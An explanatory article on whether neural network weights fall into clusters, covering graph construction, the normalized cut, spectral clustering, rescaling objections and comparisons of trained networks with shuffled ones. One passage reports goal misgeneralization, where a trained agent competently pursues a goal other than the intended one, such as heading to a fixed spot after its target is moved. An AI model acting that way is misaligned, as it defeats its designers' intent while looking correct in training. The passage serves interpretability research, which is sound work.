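# Clusters in the weights of neural networks: how they are found and whether they have separate functions

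## What does it mean to look for modules in a network's weights?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program gives good answers on a collection of examples, but this doesn't show which part of the network does what. Some researchers try to work this out from the weights. They treat the network as a graph, a set of points with lines between them, and check whether the points fall into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections to everything else. Finding such groups leaves open whether each one does a recognisable job. The core experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used networks that classify images.

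### Neurons, layers and weights

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th input, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from that input to neuron j, $b_j$ is the bias and $h_j$ is the neuron's output. Input i has almost no effect on neuron j when $w_{ij}$ is close to zero and a strong effect when $w_{ij}$ is large, whether positive or negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first layer holds the pixels and the last holds one score for each class. The layers between them are called hidden layers.

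In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. For *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues trained MLPs with 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and ten output class scores. Each network has about 400,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

A convolutional network (CNN) uses fewer weights per layer because it slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. A filter that responds to vertical edges will therefore respond to them anywhere in the image. The outputs of one filter over all positions form a channel. Since every position in a channel shares the same weights, Filan and colleagues count the whole channel as one neuron. In this research, "neuron" can therefore mean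 either a single unit of an MLP or a channel of a CNN.

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Some common additions to training change which weights end up large, and so they matter for anyone who reads structure off the weights:

- Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step (half of them, in the MLPs of 2021), so that the right answer cannot hang on any single neuron.
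- L1 regularization adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to nearly zero.
- L2 regularization penalises the sum of the squared weights instead, which shrinks the large ones most.
- Pruning sets the smallest weights to exactly zero; Filan and colleagues raised the share of zeros from 50% to 90% while training continued, which leaves an MLP of the size above with about 40,000 connections.

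The experiments repeatedly use four collections of labelled images. MNIST consists of grey handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28. Fashion-MNIST shows items of clothing in the same format and is harder to classify. The 2021 MLPs correctly classified about 98% of unseen MNIST images and 87 to 89% of unseen Fashion-MNIST images. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The usual version of ImageNet is far bigger, with over a million photographs in a thousand classes. For ImageNet, Filan and colleagues used networks that other researchers had trained, from three well-known families of CNN (VGG, ResNet and Inception).

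### Structure and function

"Modular" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation (Filan, 2024), splits modularity into structural separation and functional specialization. A network is structurally modular if its neurons fall into groups with dense connections inside each group and sparse ones between groups. A researcher can establish this from the weights alone, without running the network. A network is functionally modular if each group carries out a recognisable part of the overall task, and establishing this requires looking at what the neurons do.

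A network's clusters may not match its functions, as an analogy with a bank shows. Suppose an outsider has only a log of who rang whom inside the bank, and how often. Staff at the Leeds, Hull and York branches mostly ring others in their own branch, so the log splits neatly into three groups. Yet each branch opens accounts, grants mortgages and handles complaints, so the groups don't have separate functions. The fraud team does have one well-defined job, but its members sit in different branches and spend the day on the phone to local managers, so grouping staff by density of calls won't put them together.

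The weights show which neurons can influence which others, and how strongly, but not what signals pass between them when the network processes a particular image.

The functional sense is much the less settled of the two. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, see modules as subnetworks that implement reusable functions, and they criticized the inspection methods of the time for failing to link modules to their functionality. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* treats the definition of modularity as an open problem and proposes looking for clusters of units that function similarly. This can mean that the units respond alike to changes in the input, or that changes in the units affect the output alike. Filan instead requires that a part of the network perform some comprehensible sub-task of the whole task.

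These definitions can pick out different groups of neurons. Under the similarity definition, neurons that behave alike form a module, but a sub-task may well need neurons that behave quite differently from one another. A network could pass one test of functional modularity and fail another, so any claim that clusters "have a function" depends on which test the researchers ran.

### Why parts would help

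The interest in modules comes from interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes internally. Modern networks are too large to understand by studying neurons one at a time. Filan points out that they have up to trillions of weights, and that a single neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others. Unless the network is divided into modules, nobody can understand one component without understanding a large fraction of the rest. With modules, a researcher could study each one alone and then ask how they fit together, as programmers do when they read a long program someone else wrote.

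Filan contrasts two pictures of a deep network, both found in a standard textbook on deep learning. In the first, each layer represents features of the input that a person would recognise, starting with edges, then corners and contours, then parts of objects. Interpretability then means finding out which feature each neuron represents. In the second, the network is a program with many steps, and some of its intermediate values are more like a counter or a pointer, which help to organise the computation but correspond to nothing in the image. A search for recognisable features could miss those values. If the network is a program, the natural unit of study is the subroutine, and researchers need a way to tell where one subroutine ends and another begins.

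Filan argues for seeking modules in the weights, rather than watching the network run, because there is no agreed way to find structure larger than a neuron without first doing an interpretability analysis or restricting attention to particular inputs. A method that uses only the weights would find this structure before any such analysis, and it would not depend on someone having thought of the right test images.

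That independence matters for the dissertation's main worry, goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves as its designers want during training but competently pursues some other goal in a new setting. In a mild example that Filan cites, researchers trained an agent to reach an object that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the object, the agent still went to the original spot. An agent that seeks the object and one that seeks the spot behave identically during training, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

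All of this assumes that the structural and functional groups are the same, or at least overlap heavily. If the clusters in trained networks don't have separate functions, as with the bank's branches, even an accurate map of them is nearly useless for dividing up the work of interpretation.

### From "modular" to "clusterable"

Researchers were already grouping neurons by their connections before 2020. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) explains why the usual algorithms for finding communities in a network don't suit layered neural networks. These algorithms assume that members of a community have more connections with each other than with outsiders, which is reasonable for a network of friends. But neurons in the same layer of a layered neural network have no connections with each other, so a community within one layer cannot satisfy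 the assumption.

Watanabe and colleagues therefore put neurons in the same community if they had similar connections to the layers before and after. They trained the network with L1 regularization, then replaced each weight with 1 if its absolute value reached a threshold and with 0 otherwise. Their statistical model gives each community its own probabilities of connection to the neurons in the adjacent layers. The method alternates between estimating those probabilities from the current memberships and revising the memberships to fit the probabilities. Each neuron ends up in its most probable community. On data that consisted of several independent problems, the method correctly split the trained network into independent smaller networks. They also reported a correlation between a network's modularity and the size of its errors on new data.

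What each community did was harder to say, because the only evidence was which inputs and outputs it mainly connected to, and the picture shifted with the choice of threshold. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, went on to measure the role of each community directly. To find the effect of input i on community c, they replaced that input by its average over the training data and recorded how far the outputs of the community's neurons moved:

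$$v^{\text{in}}_{ic}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\in c}\,\sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(o_k^{(m)}-z_k^{(m)}\right)^2}$$

In this formula, $o_k^{(m)}$ is the normal output of neuron k on example m, $z_k^{(m)}$ is its output after the replacement, and n is the number of examples. A second quantity measures how far each output of the whole network moves when the community's outputs are replaced by their averages. Together, the two quantities give each structurally defined community a functional profile of what affects it and what it affects. But any set of neurons, even a random one, has such a profile, so the profile alone cannot show that a community is a natural unit.

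Later research differs most in its comparisons with random networks. *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, a preprint that Daniel Filan and colleagues posted in March 2020, defined a module as a set of neurons with strong internal and weak external connectivity. These modules could span several layers, so they had internal connections and avoided the obstacle that the NTT group had met. Filan and colleagues compared trained MLPs with random networks that had the same distribution of weights, and found that the pruned MLPs were often significantly more modular. A later revision was titled *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*.

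Two papers followed in 2021, one for each sense of modularity. In March, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* replaced the preprint and dealt only with structure. Filan and colleagues now used the term "clusterability", which they scored by the normalized cut (n-cut), a measure of how much connection weight crosses between groups. They described clusterability as a "graph-theoretic analog to modularity" and concluded only that it gave hope that networks are also "in some sense modular". They added that earlier work on learned modules, including Watanabe's, had not shown trained networks to be more modular than untrained ones or than networks with the same weights in each layer. The short announcement by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre to which several of the authors belonged, does not use the word "modular".

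In October 2021, *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod et al.) gave "modular" a functional meaning by calling a network modular to the extent that its parts perform comprehensible subtasks. The paper took groups of neurons as given and proposed to test them for importance (how much the network's performance depends on a group) and coherence (how consistently a group's neurons go with the same features of the input). Within nineteen months, largely the same researchers had used "modular" first for a property of the weights alone and then for one that can't be determined from the weights alone.

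By 2022 they had dropped it from their main claims. Casper, Hod and colleagues wrote the version for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its title, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, names the two properties separately. Filan's 2024 dissertation keeps both terms and covers the two lines of work in successive chapters.

"Clusterable" is a clumsier word than "modular", but a more careful one. A calculation on the weights can settle whether a network is clusterable. "Modular" suggests to most readers, and certainly to engineers and biologists, that the parts have separate functions. Similarly, an outsider with a company's call log could report three dense groups of callers, but the log alone wouldn't justify calling them departments.

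Researchers still look for modules in the weights, sometimes in networks where they know how many to expect. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes small networks with three hidden layers that had to learn four independent functions of their inputs. To see whether the neurons had split into four sets, one for each function, the researchers used the graph Laplacian, a matrix that summarises a graph's connections and also underlies the clustering method of Filan and colleagues. For a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, nobody knows in advance how many modules there should be, or whether there should be any.

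## How is a network turned into a graph and divided into clusters?

Filan and colleagues convert a trained network into a graph, run a standard clustering algorithm on it, and score the clusters. The steps are simple, but each one discards information or requires a choice, and a few of those choices change the result.

### Building the graph

For an MLP, each neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and the output scores. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, whose weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. An adjacency matrix A represents the graph, where $A_{ij}$ is the edge weight between neurons i and j, or 0 if they have no connection. The graph of one of the 2021 MLPs has 1,818 nodes. Pruning sometimes removes every weight into and out of a neuron. Filan and colleagues leave such neurons out of the graph because they have no role in the network.

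In a CNN the nodes are channels. The connection from one channel to a channel in the next layer is a small grid of weights (three by three in the smaller CNNs), which the researchers reduce to one number by taking its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. They got much the same results with the square root of the sum of squares. The graph covers only the hidden convolutional layers and omits the input image and the fully connected layers at the end.

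Many CNNs also have batch normalization between layers, which divides each channel's values by a running estimate of their standard deviation σ and then multiplies them by a learned factor γ. This changes how strongly one channel affects the next, so a graph built from the raw weights would be misleading. Filan and colleagues therefore multiply the weights by γ/σ first. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), a revision of the paper that proposed testing clusters for importance and coherence, uses $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$ instead, where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a channel's output to more than one later layer, and Hod and colleagues count each use of the output as a separate neuron.

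The graph omits the biases, which can determine whether a neuron has any effect. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron with a large negative bias may output zero for every image in the dataset, yet its edges can be as heavy as those of a neuron that is always active.

The graph also omits the signs of the weights. Suppose two neurons always have the same output and feed a third with weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, but the graph still has two strong edges. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the signs, scoring the clusters of recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into each other, with a signed and directed measure. This measure is the amount by which positive weight inside clusters exceeds what is expected from the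 neurons' total incoming and outgoing weights, minus the same excess for negative weight. A strong inhibitory connection between two neurons is therefore a reason to put them in different clusters, whereas in the graph of Filan and colleagues it is a reason to put them together.

Hod and colleagues also built a graph from the neurons' activity instead of the network's weights. They ran the network on a validation set and set the strength of the edge between two neurons to the square of the rank correlation between their values before the ReLU. This graph can link neurons in distant layers, but building it requires data, unlike building the weight graph.

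### Scoring a division

The score needs three quantities. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, $d_i=\sum_j A_{ij}$. The volume of a set of neurons X is the sum of their degrees, written vol(X). An edge inside X therefore counts twice, once from each end. Finally, $W(X,\bar X)$ is the total weight of the edges that run between X and the rest of the network. For a division into k clusters, the normalized cut is

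$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Each term is the share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster, so a low n-cut means well-separated clusters.

The n-cut divides by volume to avoid splitting off single nodes. The cut with the lowest total edge weight often separates just one weakly connected node from the rest of the graph, as von Luxburg (2007) points out in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. In the n-cut, a neuron alone in its cluster has a term of 1, the worst possible value, because all its edges leave the cluster.

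A network small enough to work through by hand has inputs a and b, hidden neurons c and d, and outputs e and f. Weights of 1 run along two parallel paths, a–c–e and b–d–f. The four connections that cross between the paths (a–d, b–c, c–f and d–e) have weights of 0.1. On the first path, a and e have degree 1.1 and c has degree 2.2, which gives a volume of 4.4. The crossing edges add up to 0.4. The second path is identical, so

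$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{0.4}{4.4}+\frac{0.4}{4.4}\approx 0.18$$

No other division into two does better.

Suppose the first layer is rearranged so that both of its 1s belong to input a. Input a then connects strongly to c and d, while b connects to each with a weight of 0.1. Each layer still has the same four weights, but any sensible division must cut one of a's strong connections. The best division puts b, c and e in one cluster and a, d and f in the other. The edges between the clusters have a total weight of 1.3, and the volumes are 3.5 and 5.3, so the n-cut is about 0.62. The score has more than tripled although only the arrangement of the weights has changed. The tests against shuffled networks rely on this sensitivity to arrangement.

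Filan and colleagues also give a more intuitive interpretation of the n-cut. If we cut every edge in the middle, we get two stubs, each with the full edge's weight. We then pick a cluster uniformly at random, and pick one of its stubs with probability proportional to weight. The probability that the stub's edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. In the parallel network, this is 0.18/2, or about one in eleven.

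If stubs were paired at random, regardless of cluster, a stub from cluster X would lead outside it with probability 1 − vol(X)/vol(V), where V is the whole network. Summing this over all k clusters gives an expected n-cut of k − 1, whatever their sizes. An n-cut can be judged against this baseline. A value of 8 is no better than random for nine clusters, but quite good for twenty, where the baseline is 19.

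Von Luxburg's definition of the n-cut puts a factor of ½ in front of the sum. Hod and colleagues follow it, but Filan and colleagues leave the factor out. With the factor, the parallel network's n-cut is 0.09. Von Luxburg's result linking the n-cut to random walks holds only without the factor. The factor doesn't change which division is best, but n-cuts from different papers can be compared only after checking whether each paper includes it.

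The Louvain algorithm, a popular way of finding communities in social and biological networks, is an alternative to the n-cut. It compares the strength of each connection with the strength expected in a random network whose nodes have the same degrees. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that the algorithm splits up plainly visible modules in MLPs, and that few of the pieces span the full depth of the network. Like Watanabe and colleagues, the paper attributes this to the layered structure, because even a module that spans several layers has fewer internal connections than the algorithm is suited to.

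### Finding a good division

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it in reasonable time on a large graph. Filan and colleagues instead use spectral clustering, which solves an easier problem and converts the solution into clusters.

The central object is the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its usefulness comes from one identity. Give every neuron i a number $f_i$. Then

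$$f^{\top}Lf=\frac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,(f_i-f_j)^2$$

This sum is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. If the graph consists of several pieces with no edges between them, the sum is zero whenever all neurons within each piece have the same number, even if that number differs between pieces. Von Luxburg proves that the number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of pieces, and that the corresponding eigenvectors are combinations of vectors that each mark the neurons in one piece.

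Real networks rarely split into completely separate pieces. If the edges joining the pieces are weak enough, the zero eigenvalues become small positive ones, and the eigenvectors stay close to those that marked the separate pieces. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues can therefore be used to find the groups.

To match the n-cut, the algorithm uses the normalized Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}L$, which takes account of the neurons' degrees. Suppose there are to be two clusters, X and the rest. Let f take one positive value on X and one negative value elsewhere, with the sizes of the two values set by the volumes:

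$$f_i=\sqrt{\frac{\text{vol}(\bar X)}{\text{vol}(X)}}\ \text{ on } X,\qquad f_i=-\sqrt{\frac{\text{vol}(X)}{\text{vol}(\bar X)}}\ \text{ on } \bar X$$

With this choice, $f^{\top}Lf$ equals the n-cut times the volume of the whole network. Minimizing one minimizes the other, and the problem is as hard as ever, because f may take only two values. The trick is to drop that restriction and let f take any real values, subject to conditions on its average and overall size. Mathematicians call this a relaxation. The solution is then the eigenvector of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue, which standard software can compute quickly. (The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, and its eigenvector gives every neuron the same number.)

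In the parallel network, the relaxation gives the exact solution. The second eigenvector is 1 on a, c and e and −1 on b, d and f, and its eigenvalue is 0.18, the same as the n-cut.

For k clusters, the algorithm computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector, and these k numbers are its coordinates in a k-dimensional space. Strongly connected neurons tend to be close together in this space. Another algorithm, k-means, then groups the points. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its assigned points. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

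In the rearranged network, the conversion back to clusters goes slightly wrong. The second eigenvalue is 0.42, below the best n-cut of 0.62, because a vector of arbitrary numbers can score lower than any actual division. The eigenvector is roughly 1.4 at e, 1 at c, −1 at d and −1.4 at f, but 0 at both inputs. The inputs have identical coordinates, so k-means puts them in the same cluster. This gives an n-cut of 0.63, slightly worse than the best division, which separates the inputs.

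The loss here is trivial, but it can be large. Von Luxburg stresses that the relaxation doesn't guarantee a good solution. Her example, which uses a measure closely related to the n-cut, is a family of ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing. The best way to halve such a ladder cuts two edges, but spectral clustering always splits it lengthwise, which cuts more edges the longer the ladder is. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review of the field, also says that the relation between the relaxed problem and the original is unclear. According to von Luxburg, the method is popular because it reduces to simple linear algebra, even though its solutions aren't especially good.

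The argument from weak joining edges gives little reassurance either, because it applies to graphs that are almost disconnected, and trained MLPs are far from that. With twelve clusters, about three quarters of a typical cluster's edge weight connects it to other clusters, even after pruning. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a different measure of clusterability and also describe the spectral clusters of trained models as "highly enmeshed".

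A published n-cut is therefore the score of the division that the algorithm found. Another division may have a lower n-cut, so a high score is weaker evidence that a network lacks clusters than a low score is that it has them. The result also varies slightly between runs because k-means starts from random centres. Filan and colleagues normally keep the best of ten starts, but the clusters were less stable in the large ImageNet networks, so they used a hundred for those.

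The clusters usually span several layers. Hod and colleagues split each cluster by layer into subclusters before studying what the neurons do, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. They also tried clustering each layer separately, using only its connections to the adjacent layers.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Spectral clustering returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, whether or not the network contains them. Filan and colleagues asked for 12. Hod and colleagues asked for 16, or 32 in ImageNet networks. They got similar results when they repeated some of the smaller experiments with 8 and 12.

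Filan and colleagues also tested other values of k, the number of clusters, on pruned MLPs. The table gives the mean n-cut for networks trained on MNIST without dropout, followed by the n-cut divided by k. The last column gives (k − 1)/k, which is what the n-cut divided by k would be if connections were unrelated to the clusters.

| Clusters (k) | Mean n-cut | Chance of leaving the cluster | Chance if connections ignored clusters |
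|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 50% | 75% |
| 7 | 4.56 | 65% | 86% |
| 10 | 7.14 | 71% | 90% |
| 12 | 8.88 | 74% | 92% |

None of the 40 networks tested, on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, was significantly more clusterable than its own shuffles when divided into two clusters (k = 2), but nearly all were with 4, 7 or 10. This is despite the last two columns, where two clusters look like the best description of the network by a wide margin. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any k that isn't too small or close to the number of neurons, but they don't explain why they don't hold for k = 2.

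If pruning thins every layer equally and all the surviving weights have the same size, a rough calculation gives an n-cut of 0.34 for a division with the pixels and the first hidden layer in one cluster and all later layers in the other. Only the connections between the first and second hidden layers cross that boundary. The measured values are between 0.31 and 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks, so the algorithm probably just separates the early layers from the late ones. That division follows from the sizes of the layers, which neither training nor shuffling changes, so it would be a good cut of the graph without being evidence about modules.

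There are less arbitrary ways to choose k. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* sorts the eigenvalues of the Laplacian and looks for the largest jump between neighbours. A layer with four separate modules should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1, so the jump comes after the fourth. This works well if the modules are separate, but a heavily interconnected network may have no clear jump. The research on Dale's principle instead repeats the clustering for every k from 2 to 10, which at least shows whether a conclusion depends on one value.

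### Tiny disconnected groups

Some of the MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained with L2 regularization had an n-cut of almost zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had practically no connection to the rest of the network. By n-cut alone, these would have been the most modular networks in the study.

Dividing by volume penalizes a small cluster only if it has edges to the outside. A group with no such edges adds zero to the n-cut, even if it contains only two neurons. If there are eleven such groups, the algorithm can make each one a cluster and put all the other neurons in the twelfth. Hardly any edges then cross between clusters, so the n-cut is close to zero, but the twelfth cluster is the whole working network, undivided. Von Luxburg warns more generally that if a graph has more separate pieces than the requested number of clusters, spectral clustering will trivially return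 pieces as clusters. She advises making sure in advance that the graph has few pieces and almost no isolated nodes.

Filan and colleagues retrained the affected networks until the n-cut was well above zero because they felt, surely correctly, that the near-zero values misrepresented the bulk of the network. But discarding runs on the basis of the quantity being measured is an awkward remedy, and they report only that the problem arose "occasionally", so a reader can't tell how many L2 runs were discarded. They could have kept every run by removing the islands and clustering what was left.

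### Same function, different score

The most serious objection to the n-cut is that two networks can compute exactly the same function and have different scores.

The weights of a ReLU network can be changed without changing its behaviour, because multiplying the input to a ReLU neuron by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. If one multiplies a hidden neuron's bias and all the weights into it by 10, and divides all the weights out of it by 10, every later neuron receives the same input as before. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this operation for any positive factor and calls it neuron-wise rescaling. Each hidden neuron can have its own factor, so every ReLU network belongs to an infinite family of networks with different weights and identical behaviour. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls this family the network's "ReLU scale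 orbit".

When neuron c in the parallel network is rescaled this way, its incoming weights change from 1 and 0.1 to 10 and 1, and its outgoing weights from 1 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.01. The best n-cut rises from 0.18 to 0.28, so the network now looks less clusterable. The clusters also change. Output e used to have a strong edge to c and a weak one to d, but now both edges weigh 0.1. Cutting either edge adds the same amount to the cut, so e's cluster depends on the volumes. The best division puts e with b, d and f, since keeping it with a and c would give an n-cut of 0.29. But c's signal is now ten times larger, so e depends on c exactly as much as before.

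Rescaling can also make a network look far more clusterable without changing its function. Suppose we take the rearranged network, where both strong first-layer weights belong to input a, and divide the incoming weights of c and d by 10 and multiply their outgoing weights by 10. The first layer, which doesn't divide cleanly into clusters, now contributes almost nothing to the graph, and the second layer, which does, dominates it. The best n-cut falls from 0.62 to 0.19, close to the parallel network's value.

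Rescaling also changes other measurements on weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that one popular measure, the width of the loss valley around a trained network, lost credibility for this reason.

Filan and colleagues dealt with the problem in only one set of experiments, in which they trained networks with an added penalty for being hard to cluster. Training could have lowered this penalty by rescaling neurons until more weights were close to zero, which they said would not make the network more modular "in any real sense". To prevent this, they rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. They chose this value because it preserves the benefits of a common method for setting a network's initial weights.

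This normalization is described only for the penalty. The definition of a network's n-cut doesn't include it, so the scores of ordinarily trained networks depend on the scale each neuron happened to have when training ended.

Normalizing every network before measuring it would have helped to some extent, because networks that differ only by rescaling would get the same score. The original and rescaled versions of the parallel network, for example, become identical under this procedure, and both score 0.18. But this would not show that the score is the right one. The value √2 is a convention chosen for training, and there is no special reason to expect it to reveal modules. In the rearranged network, it raises the best n-cut from 0.62 to 0.78.

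Comparing a network with its own shuffles doesn't remove the objection, because rescaling a neuron also changes the set of weights being shuffled. The objection probably applies most to comparisons between training methods. Among networks that differ only by such rescaling, the L2 penalty is lowest, ignoring biases, when the squares of each hidden neuron's incoming weights have the same sum as the squares of its outgoing weights. L2 regularization therefore pushes neurons towards one particular scale. If networks trained with and without it have different n-cuts, some of the difference may come from the scale of the neurons rather than from how work is divided within the network.

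## Are trained networks more clusterable than random ones?

Most of the trained MLPs that Filan and colleagues tested in 2021 were more clusterable than random networks, as were six large networks trained on ImageNet. Most of the smaller convolutional networks were not. Where trained networks were more clusterable, the difference was often only a few per cent.

### Two kinds of random network

If connections were unrelated to the clusters, the expected n-cut for twelve clusters would be 11. Spectral clustering looks for a good division in any graph, so even a random network usually scores somewhat below that. To judge a trained network's score, one has to compare it with the scores that the same algorithm gives random networks.

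The simplest random network for comparison is a freshly initialized one, which has the same architecture as the trained network and the random weights that training starts from. Filan and colleagues generated 100 of these for each architecture they trained themselves. The MLPs had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, the small CNNs between 10.90 and 10.95, and the VGGs between 8.45 and 8.63. If a trained MLP has an n-cut of 9, the number and size of its layers can't explain the difference, because the fresh networks have the same layers. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the preprint that the 2021 paper replaced, points out that multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged, so a general growth of the weights can't explain it either.

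But training could lower the n-cut in an uninteresting way. It makes some weights much larger than others, and pruning then removes nine in ten weights. Partitions with a low n-cut are easier to find in such an uneven graph, even if the heavy edges are in random places.

To control for this, Filan and colleagues randomly rearrange the weights within each layer of the trained network and cluster the result. For a CNN, they build the graph first and then shuffle its edge weights, which amounts to changing which two channels each small grid of weights connects. Every layer keeps the same weights, including zeros, so any difference in n-cut must come from their arrangement. They call a network "absolutely" clusterable if its n-cut is low, and "relatively" clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions.

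Shuffling changes how neurons are grouped, but it also evens out their total connection weight. In a trained network, some neurons have far more connection weight than others. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST images are almost always black, so without regularization training hardly changes their weights, while the weights on central pixels can grow. Shuffling spreads the large weights evenly over all the pixels. After pruning, the trained graph can also have fewer nodes than its shuffled versions, because the researchers leave out neurons that have lost all their weights, and practically every neuron in a shuffled network keeps some. This unevenness may account for part of any difference in n-cut.

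The Louvain algorithm's baseline does account for differences between strong and weak neurons. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* gives the expected weight between neurons i and j as $d_i d_j/\text{vol}(V)$, which grows with the degree of each. However, this baseline ignores the layers, so it assigns an expected weight to pairs of neurons in the same layer, which can't be connected. A control that preserved both the layers and each neuron's degree would be stricter than either.

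### p-values and Z-scores

Filan and colleagues made 50 shuffles of each network, or 100 for the ImageNet models, and computed a one-sided p-value:

$$p=\frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

Here n is the number of shuffles and r is the number of those shuffles whose n-cut is at least as low as the trained network's. Only low n-cuts count as evidence of clusterability, so a network with a higher n-cut than all its shuffles gets a p-value of 1.

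With 50 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/51, which is just under 0.02. With 100 it can't go below 1/101, or just under 0.01. A network that narrowly beats all its shuffles therefore gets the same p-value as one that beats them easily. The Z-score separates these cases by counting standard deviations:

$$Z=\frac{\text{n-cut of the trained network}-\text{mean n-cut of its shuffles}}{\text{standard deviation of the shuffles' n-cuts}}$$

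On MNIST, unpruned MLPs trained without regularization lie about 4 standard deviations below their shuffles, and pruned MLPs trained with dropout lie about 23 below. Yet every network in both groups has the same p-value, 1/51.

A single result at this floor is fairly weak evidence, since one network in 51 would reach it by chance. But Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each condition, and the probability of all five reaching it by chance is about 1 in 345 million.

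### Results with twelve clusters

The table gives the main results from 2021. The rows for MLPs, small CNNs and CIFAR-10 VGGs are averages over five networks, and each ImageNet row is for one network. The "Difference" column shows how far the trained network's n-cut is below (−) or above (+) the mean for its shuffles. The last column gives the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles.

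| Network | Training | N-cut | Mean of shuffles | Difference | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | −1.4% | 5 of 5 |
| | dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | −3.2% | 5 of 5 |
| | L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | +39% | 0 of 5 |
| | L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | +2.7% | 1 of 5 |
| | pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | −3.3% | 5 of 5 |
| | pruning, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | −9.7% | 5 of 5 |
| | pruning, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | +270% | 0 of 5 |
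| | pruning, L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | −3.1% | 3 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | plain | 10.69 | 10.67 | +0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| | L2 | 8.05 | 10.25 | −21% | 5 of 5 |
| | pruning, dropout | 10.27 | 10.07 | +1.9% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | plain | 8.19 | 3.82 | +114% | 0 of 5 |
| | dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | +6.8% | 0 of 5 |
| | pruning, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | −21% | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | as published | 7.80 | 8.21 | −5.0% | 1 of 1 |
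| VGG-19, ImageNet | as published | 7.33 | 7.66 | −4.2% | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | as published | 7.90 | 8.51 | −7.2% | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | as published | 6.318 | 6.375 | −0.9% | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | as published | 4.125 | 4.185 | −1.4% | 1 of 1 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | as published | 2.906 | 2.938 | −1.1% | 0 of 1 (below 99 of 100) |

The clearest results are for MLPs trained without L1 or L2 regularization. Filan and colleagues trained 20 of these on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, half of them with dropout, and measured each before and after pruning. Each of the 40 measurements was lower than those for all 50 shuffles.

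Dropout widens the gap in clusterability between trained and random networks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports this result despite giving a reason to expect less clusterability. Dropout can switch off any neuron, so it should encourage later neurons to spread their weight over many inputs.

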